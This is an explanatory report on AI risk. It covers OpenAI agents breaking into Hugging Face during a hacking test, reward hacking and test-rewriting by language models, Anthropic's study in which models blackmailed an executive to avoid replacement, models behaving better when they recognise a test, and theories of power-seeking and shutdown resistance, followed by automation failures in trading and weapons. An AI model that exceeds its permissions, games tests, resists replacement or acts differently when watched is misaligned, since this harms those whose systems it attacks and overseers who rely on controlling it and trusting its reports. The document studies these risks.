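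Many of the agents at Hugging Face noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and the investigators found none that thought it was permitted. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to join. Another agent, although it had itself found the stolen credentials, vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so.

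Test conditions clearly contributed. For 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

But people also set agents impossible tasks outside hacking tests, usually without meaning to. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to break through the network restrictions to get them. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that fed into the research model, and that training had reinforced it. The hacking test therefore probably brought out a habit the model had already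 learned.

AISI's runs are further evidence of this. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The reason an agent acted without authorisation affects which remedy will work. Narrower permissions would have prevented both deletions, whatever caused them. They are less reliable against an agent that looks for ways round its limits, because the limits then have to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them as well as accidents.

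### What the counts can show

The published figures give wildly different impressions of how often agents do this. The split by model in AISI's runs follows from its totals.

| Group | Runs or agents | With unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
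| OpenAI, all agents started on ExploitGym | Tens of thousands | About 700 | A few per cent at most |
| OpenAI, agents on the message board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | At least 480 | Over 90% |

AISI's overall rate of 8% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. Differences between the models can't explain much of this gap, since both sets include Mythos 5. AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic counted all the runs in which a model could have obtained it, presumably including many where the model had no reason to try.

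The runs were also not independent. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined in within hours of one agent's discovery. The 700 agents are therefore closer to one event than to 700 when estimating how often such attacks begin, though the 90% is the more worrying figure for how large an attack can become. AISI's five other models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence of a low rate, because 44 runs without an incident are compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%.

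None of this shows how often agents act without authorisation in ordinary use, because few customers ask an agent to break into a computer, and fewer do so with the filters off. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Both statements are plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own product.

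A low rate could still produce many incidents. If one agent in 100 would attack outside systems under test conditions, and normal product settings cut that rate by a factor of 100, one in 10,000 would still attack. A company whose agents handled a million tasks a day, each as likely to lead to an attack as the test task, would then see 100 attacks a day. Most real tasks are much less likely to lead to one, but nobody has published a figure for how much less.

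The known cases are also an incomplete sample. Lemkin's and Yue's losses are known because they posted about them, and Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them, months after the first occurred. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code are the closest thing to data on everyday work, but they come from flagged sessions rather than a random sample.

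## Why might a capable machine act against its developers' wishes?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, though nobody had told them to attack it. Some researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour well before anyone sold AI agents. They argued that developers would give machines goals slightly different from the ones they intended, and that machines good at planning would find unforeseen ways to reach those goals. They also expected many such machines to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. In the worst case, machines would permanently take control away from people.

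### How a machine gets the wrong goal

Developers often train an AI system by scoring its behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and behaviour they don't want can also score highly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system whose task was to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its developers rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick at the moment of release. It learned to turn the red brick on end and let it fall, which earned the reward without any stacking.

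Language models find similar shortcuts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, reports that the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. For example, a program that always returns 5 will pass a test that checks whether it can add 2 and 3. The model also sometimes rewrote the tests. Some users complained that it hid these tricks in other files. Those complaints are anecdotes, but Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate the cheating itself.

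A machine can also learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards the right one. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had nearly always helped it open chests during training, so nobody could tell that it had learned the wrong goal until its surroundings changed.

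Developers can't easily look inside a system to check whether it has a goal they would object to. A neural network consists of a vast set of numbers, and researchers can interpret only part of what those numbers do. A system with such a goal would also have a reason to hide it.

### Why greater ability may not help

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a more intelligent machine would not necessarily pursue what its developers meant it to. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could still aim only to count grains of sand. The thesis concerns which machines are possible and leaves open how likely developers are to build one with bad goals.

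Ability can also make a faulty goal more dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone alive several tumours so that it can test millions of compounds on people, which is the fastest way to find a cure. A weaker machine with the same goal might never find this plan and couldn't carry it out.

Thorstad thinks examples like this are out of date because they assume that people must write a goal as a short formula, which the machine then follows exactly. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

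This shows that the model could recognise the plan as wrong, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. Many of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but went ahead anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in a test called ODCV-Bench, where some leading models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a performance target, even when they recognised what they were doing.

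Thorstad's argument is still partly persuasive. Breaking into a company to pass a test is far less serious than harming everyone alive, and a model's moral knowledge may restrain it more as the harm gets larger. Every system is probably misaligned to some degree. Thorstad points out that even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The important question is whether developers will deploy systems misaligned badly enough to treat the loss of human control as acceptable, and the examples so far don't answer it.

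### Staying on and gathering resources

Instrumental goals are goals that help achieve other goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to have several of them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), about the same paper, uses the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, regardless of whom it harms.

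Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, and it wins 50 a day. Its owners plan to switch it off in 10 days, although it could run for 100. If it complies, it wins 500 games. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up two days of play, it wins 4,900. The robot has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, as long as it has a goal it can still pursue after day 10.

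If the machine's goal is instead to win as many games as possible today, a shutdown in 10 days' time does not affect that goal, and resisting it would only waste playing time. The argument therefore applies most strongly to machines whose goals extend far into the future.

Machines would also have a reason to protect their goals. If someone reprogrammed the chess robot to play draughts, it would win fewer chess games, so it would resist being reprogrammed. Bostrom thinks that for software, protecting goals may matter more than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops. Both he and Omohundro list exceptions. For example, a machine might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain.

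Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file them.

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals, which may be true, from the further claim that most intelligent agents would pursue power, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

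Most people have similar scruples. A machine would have them only if its training instilled them, and training can go wrong in the ways the Lego and chest experiments showed. The case for worry therefore depends both on how useful power is and on how well developers can instil such scruples.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to formalize this argument mathematically. They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They ask what optimal policies have in common when the rewards could be in any of the states.

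In their simplest example, the agent starts at a fork. It can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or one of two rooms. Together, the rooms contain three places where it can stay indefinitely. If only the long-run average reward counts, the agent should settle wherever the reward is highest.

Suppose the four resting places, including shutdown, have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, and shutdown has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. This share rises as resting places are added. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, suggests that in the video game Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

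Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve whatever goal it might have:

power of a state = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over reward functions of (V − R)

Here V is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, R is the reward of the state itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

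Power in this sense means having options. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of distributing the rewards, and that optimal policies tend to keep options open.

The theorems prove much less about real AI systems, because they cover optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe all the relevant facts. They expected their conclusions to hold more widely but hadn't proved it. They also conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said they didn't formally understand when power-seeking in their sense disempowers anyone. Turner has since accepted a critic's view that studying optimal policies was misguided, though he still thinks the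 theorems are informative about goals inside a system that plans.

The 2022 paper drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. The agent only needs to make decisions in a way that is "retargetable", meaning that people can redirect it to many different outcomes by changing something such as its reward. If most possible outcomes require the agent to stay on, most targets will lead it to stay on.

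Both papers count possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most ways of shuffling a person's values favour a crime, but it wouldn't make a decent person any more likely to commit one.

He also shows that the counting can give strange results. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of 97 harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. Once the agent enters Dreamland, it can never leave. It can also stay in any of three states outside Dreamland. By the same reasoning, 97% of reward distributions would now lead the agent into Dreamland. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make machines harmless. If it seems absurd, because a sensible agent would value all those states about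 equally, then the original count is also a poor guide to whether an agent would resist shutdown.

A defender can reply that the theorems still shift the burden of proof. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. If shutdown is best under only a few of the possible goals, developers have to give the system one of those few, and their methods for doing so are imperfect. This reading seems fair, but it makes the theorems a reason to study how training shapes goals rather than a forecast of what trained systems will do.

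### The off-switch game

A machine doesn't have to resist shutdown if it is unsure whether its plan is what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what the person values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off.

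Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If it waits, and the person always judges correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one doesn't:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is worth 6 more, because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacked. Real people make mistakes, so suppose the person judges correctly with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad. The value of waiting is now:

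0.7 × q × 10 + 0.3 × (1 − q) × (−20) = 13q − 6

This exceeds 1 if q is greater than 7/13, or about 54%, so the robot should wait even for a person who does only slightly better than a coin toss.

The answer depends heavily on how confident the robot is that its plan is good. The following table changes only that confidence and keeps the same payoffs.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | How often the judge must be right for waiting to pay |
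|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | More than 54% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | More than 82% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | More than 98% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never pays |

A robot that is certain its plan is good expects to learn nothing from the person, so it sees no benefit in waiting for approval. It calculates that a perfect judge would let the plan proceed anyway, while a fallible one might stop it by mistake. The robot may be wrong to be certain, but its calculation doesn't include that possibility. This is why some researchers consider a machine with a fixed, unquestioned goal especially dangerous.

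Approving a bad plan and refusing a good one also have different effects. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let through about 86% of dangerous commands. If a judge approved bad plans at that rate but never refused a good one, waiting would be worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.86 × 20, or about 1.8. A robot with 70% confidence should still wait, but the benefit of waiting over acting falls from 6 to 0.8, and that figure doesn't include any loss from the delay.

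Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer to a human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car can choose fairly well what to do and the child can't. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants also makes it hold back from useful actions. The researchers found that the loss from this excess caution grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, so keeping a complex system willing to defer may be harder.

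The model assumes that the robot makes only one decision and that the person is its only source of information. If the robot could learn the person's preferences some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find them out and then decide for itself.

The game also assumes that the robot's real aim is to benefit the person. A robot that only wanted to win chess games would gain nothing from knowing that its owner disapproved. The game therefore shows why a well-meaning machine should accept correction, but not how to build one. Bengio's Scientist AI would avoid the problem by having no goals.

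### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested whether current models would resist being replaced. The researchers placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where each could read and send emails without approval. In the best-known scenario, they told the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model later that day, and that the executive was having an affair.

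Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models also acted harmfully when they faced only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their goal and the company's. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

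This closely resembles Omohundro's chess robot, but the researchers designed the situation to produce it. They put the affair and the planned replacement side by side in a short set of emails and blocked most harmless responses. A language model might treat the emails as the start of a thriller and continue the story as a writer would. If so, the experiment would be weak evidence about the model's goals, though blackmail would harm a real executive whatever the reason for it. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

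The models' written reasoning is some evidence against that objection. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. One would expect the opposite if it had been playing along with an obvious fiction. But the comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the researchers didn't control which runs the model took to be real.

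Newer models have done much better. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never behaved this way in the same kind of scenario. But the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, some of the misbehaviour returned, though less than in earlier models. So the improvement seems partly real, but the test scores probably exaggerate it.

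A good result on one test is also a poor guide to results on others. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four safety tests, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and misaligned goals. They found no evidence that the tests ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Four tests are too few to rule out weak agreement, but a developer who relied on any one of them could easily pick the wrong model.

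### Carlsmith's estimate

Few people have tried to estimate the probability that the whole argument is true. Carlsmith did this in 2021 by dividing it into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so that he could multiply the probabilities together. The last premise refers to an existential catastrophe, which means one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

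| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
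| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The estimate is one person's careful opinion, and he presents it that way. His central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The estimate covers only misaligned systems that seek power, so it leaves out people who use obedient AI systems to seize power.

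Splitting an argument into many premises can also make its conclusion seem too unlikely. The probabilities of six fairly likely premises multiply to a small number, and someone who hesitates to call any premise nearly certain will always end up with a low estimate. Carlsmith tried to correct for this by rewriting the argument with three premises. He again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then too used to the original six for this to be much of a check.

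Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, doubling or halving any one of them doubles or halves the total. If the first two premises were certain, the total would be about 10%. Companies already build agents, which is some evidence for the second premise, but today's agents may still fall short of the systems he meant.

Even the lowest figure in his range, 1%, is ten times the risk in the head-office example, where a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rogue branch manager was enough to make delegation the worst choice.

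### Objections to the estimate

Thorstad complains that people who make this argument rarely explain what they mean by power. Turner and colleagues use it to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals, which a machine could use to help people. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways in which humanity might be disempowered, and many cases could fall well short of catastrophe. For instance, people who depended on machines for most decisions but could still overrule them would have lost only some of their power. Someone could accept the fifth premise in a weak sense and then apply the sixth, which is plausible only in a strong sense.

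Carlsmith was more precise in some places than this suggests. He illustrated "high-impact" in the fourth premise with damage of more than a trillion dollars. He also set a date, whereas *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates the first premise as systems arriving in the "not-too-distant future", which is far more difficult to disprove. Other terms, such as "much harder", remain vague. This vagueness makes the estimate less reliable, but it doesn't make it too high, because a reader who can't tell what a premise means has no better reason to give it 10% than 70%.

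Another objection is that trained systems need not pursue long-range goals. The chess robot resists shutdown only if its goal includes games after the shutdown, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces goals of that kind. A language model may have learned many habits and rules, some of them conflicting, with no single aim behind them. Training could also fail to produce ambitious goals because it never rewarded planning on that scale.

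The usual reply is that developers are trying to build systems that can work towards a result for days or weeks, because customers will pay for that. To finish a long job, a system has to deal with obstacles, including losing access to its computer. But its goal might end with the job, which would limit how much power would be useful to it.

Agents with shorter-term goals can also do serious harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. This objection is therefore strong against the later premises, in which machines take over permanently, but much weaker against the concern that agents may break rules and damage other people's systems.

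The most hopeful objection is that people will notice faults early and correct them. Developers release systems gradually, and weaker systems make mistakes that expose problems. A company whose agents blackmail executives will also lose customers. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 took only a few months. Aviation became safe in a similar way, as investigators traced crashes to their causes and regulators required changes.

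Correction works only on faults that people detect and act on. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue. The experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that training against bad behaviour may also teach a system to recognise tests, so the faults that survive could be the hardest to detect. If a machine is capable enough to take control, its developers might not be able to correct it afterwards.

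How much to trust early correction probably matters more than the other two objections. Someone who trusts it a great deal might cut Carlsmith's fifth premise from 40% to 10%, which would lower the overall probability to 1.3%. Someone who thinks correction will remove mostly the visible faults would leave the premise at 40% or raise it. There are examples of both outcomes so far, all from systems much less capable than the ones Carlsmith had in mind.

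## Can handing over decisions do harm when every machine works as intended?

Carlsmith's estimate covers only machines that seek power over people. Automated systems without any aims of their own can also do great harm, because they can act faster than anyone can correct them or react to one another in ways their designers did not foresee. If rivals automate for fear of falling behind, they may all face a risk none wanted.

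### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it made a mistake with new software that cost it over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, which regulates American share trading, explains how this happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. For an order of 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders for 100 and then stop. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded and did not retest the function. From then on, Power Peg could not detect when an order was complete.

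In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so Knight meant to delete the old function. But a technician didn't install the new code on one server. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. Within 45 minutes, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

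Nobody at Knight intended this, but no equipment broke down, and each server ran the code installed on it. The staff also had warnings before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw huge holdings appear on a monitoring screen that couldn't stop the orders and didn't display the firm's limits. The technical team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

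Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, at an average of $148 million a minute. The account that held them had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. At the average rate, an automatic stop set at $50 million would have ended the trading after about 20 seconds, without anyone having to understand the fault. The SEC also concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode.

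### The Flash Crash

Unlike the Knight failure, in which one firm's software went wrong, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 happened while many firms' programs were doing roughly what their owners wanted. American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading, investigated the crash together and published their main findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

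The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investor's program starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3%, and share prices follow |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders pass contracts back and forth as the price drops further |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
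| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the selling program was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is sensible when heavy trading means there are many buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. Trading volume rose although few people wanted to keep what they bought, so the program sold faster.

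A simplified example shows when the program's own sales cause it to sell more and more. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If fast traders pass each of these on until it has changed hands 15 times, they create a volume of 13,500. The program then sells 1,215, which creates a volume of 18,225, and its sales keep growing by 35% a minute. If each contract changes hands only five times, the volume falls to 4,500 and the program's sales shrink each minute. Sales grow only if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1/0.09).

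Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to increase them bought only about 50,000, according to official figures quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The remaining 30,000 or so went to traders who did not want to hold them.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how the fall reached the share market. Traders who profit from small price differences between related markets bought the E-Mini, which had become cheap, and sold shares, which had not yet fallen. This trading normally keeps prices consistent, but here it spread the fall.

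Many firms had also programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price movement, so that a person could check what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that most of the buyers disappeared. According to the official report, a few shares then sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

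The E-Mini's five-second halt was also automatic. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that a widening gap between buying and selling prices set it off. The halt is meant to keep a fall from triggering stop-loss orders, which sell automatically below a chosen price and can push the price down further. During the halt nobody could pass contracts on, and buyers had time to place orders. According to slides from the SEC (2010), the rebound began at this point. The selling program went on selling as before until about 2:51, while prices rose.

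Stopping one market did not protect the others, since many of the strangest share trades came after the E-Mini's halt. Regulators then introduced a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. But on 24 August 2015, a later version of these rules stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it hard to value funds that held halted shares.

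The initial cause of the crash is less certain. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake sell orders that day, and he pleaded guilty to market manipulation in 2016. But any large burst of selling could have started the feedback.

### Defending against missiles

Exchanges can pause trading because the shares will still be there five minutes later, but a warship's crew can't pause an incoming missile. Suppose an anti-ship missile flying at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away. The crew has about 37 seconds to detect, identify and destroy it. If eight missiles arrive together, the crew has less than five seconds for each. This is why the Aegis system and some other defensive weapons can fire without human approval.

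In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer in a US Army Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had not prepared them for false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

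The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it. That automation and trust suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, all successfully by the board's count, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Mistaking even one flight in 20,000 for a missile would produce about two errors, the number of friendly aircraft Patriot shot down.

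The board recommended more human control over firing. That might help, but a person approved the shot at the Tornado, with little information beyond the computer's classification. A working identification signal or a narrower definition of a hostile missile would probably have done more to prevent it. As with the pump in the chemical plant, a system that makes sense when real threats are common may be a bad choice when they are rare, so commanders need to be able to change its settings quickly.

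### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A weapon is only semi-autonomous if an operator has to select the individual targets or specific group it engages, as when a missile steers itself to an aircraft a pilot has chosen. A weapon does not qualify as semi-autonomous if the operator chooses only a type of target, such as a particular model of tank.

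The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Each weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before full development, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

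Weapons that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle do not need this review if an operator can intervene and the targets are equipment, not people. Patriot is broadly this kind of defence. These weapons must still be tested, but the exemption relies heavily on the operator being able to intervene in time. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

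Human Rights Watch (2023) says the phrase about human judgment is as ambiguous as it was in the directive's first version, from 2012. The phrase probably has to be flexible to cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts tanks, but that flexibility also makes breaches hard to prove. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it does not bind the CIA, police forces or border guards.

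The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (a September 2026 deadline) and yearly reviews after that.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who may set limits on how the military uses AI. The armed forces had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. But Anthropic refused to authorise their use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

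In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that follows the appeals court's opinion, reports that he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and that the company refused the day before.

The government then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. It also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

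The courts have split. In August the California court ruled that the declaration was invalid under one law and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel declaration under another law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, even though Anthropic had no hostile intent. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists the case as still open in November.

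The government argues that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. This argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but not a company's managers, and soldiers need equipment that works when they rely on it. But "any lawful use" is a loose limit, because few laws deal specifically with autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive.

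Both sides also cited the unpredictability of language models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at a hearing in May worried that the model might not work as the government wanted. That is a reason to be wary of depending on Claude, and an equally good reason not to let any language model choose whom to attack.

The June memorandum is meant to settle the matter for future contracts. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on, and to bring in models from several suppliers. Agencies can then replace a supplier that objects to a use with one that does not.

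### International talks and nuclear weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, but at the start of 2026 no treaty specifically restricted them. The talks work by consensus, so any of the larger military powers can block an agreement. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain. Its drafts would prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restrict the others, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate.

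Most countries want to go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold additional talks, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. Many governments want to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. The United States has preferred the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Washington research centre CNAS (2023) describes as a centrepiece of the US position at the UN.

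Nuclear powers have found it easier to agree on human control of launch decisions. In 2022 the United States said that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

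These are political statements, and no inspections verify them. A pledge about the decision may also leave out the systems that shape it. If software reports an attack and a leader has ten minutes to respond, the leader formally decides but relies heavily on the software being right. The American wording is better here because it covers the information leaders receive as well as the launch.

### Language models in war games

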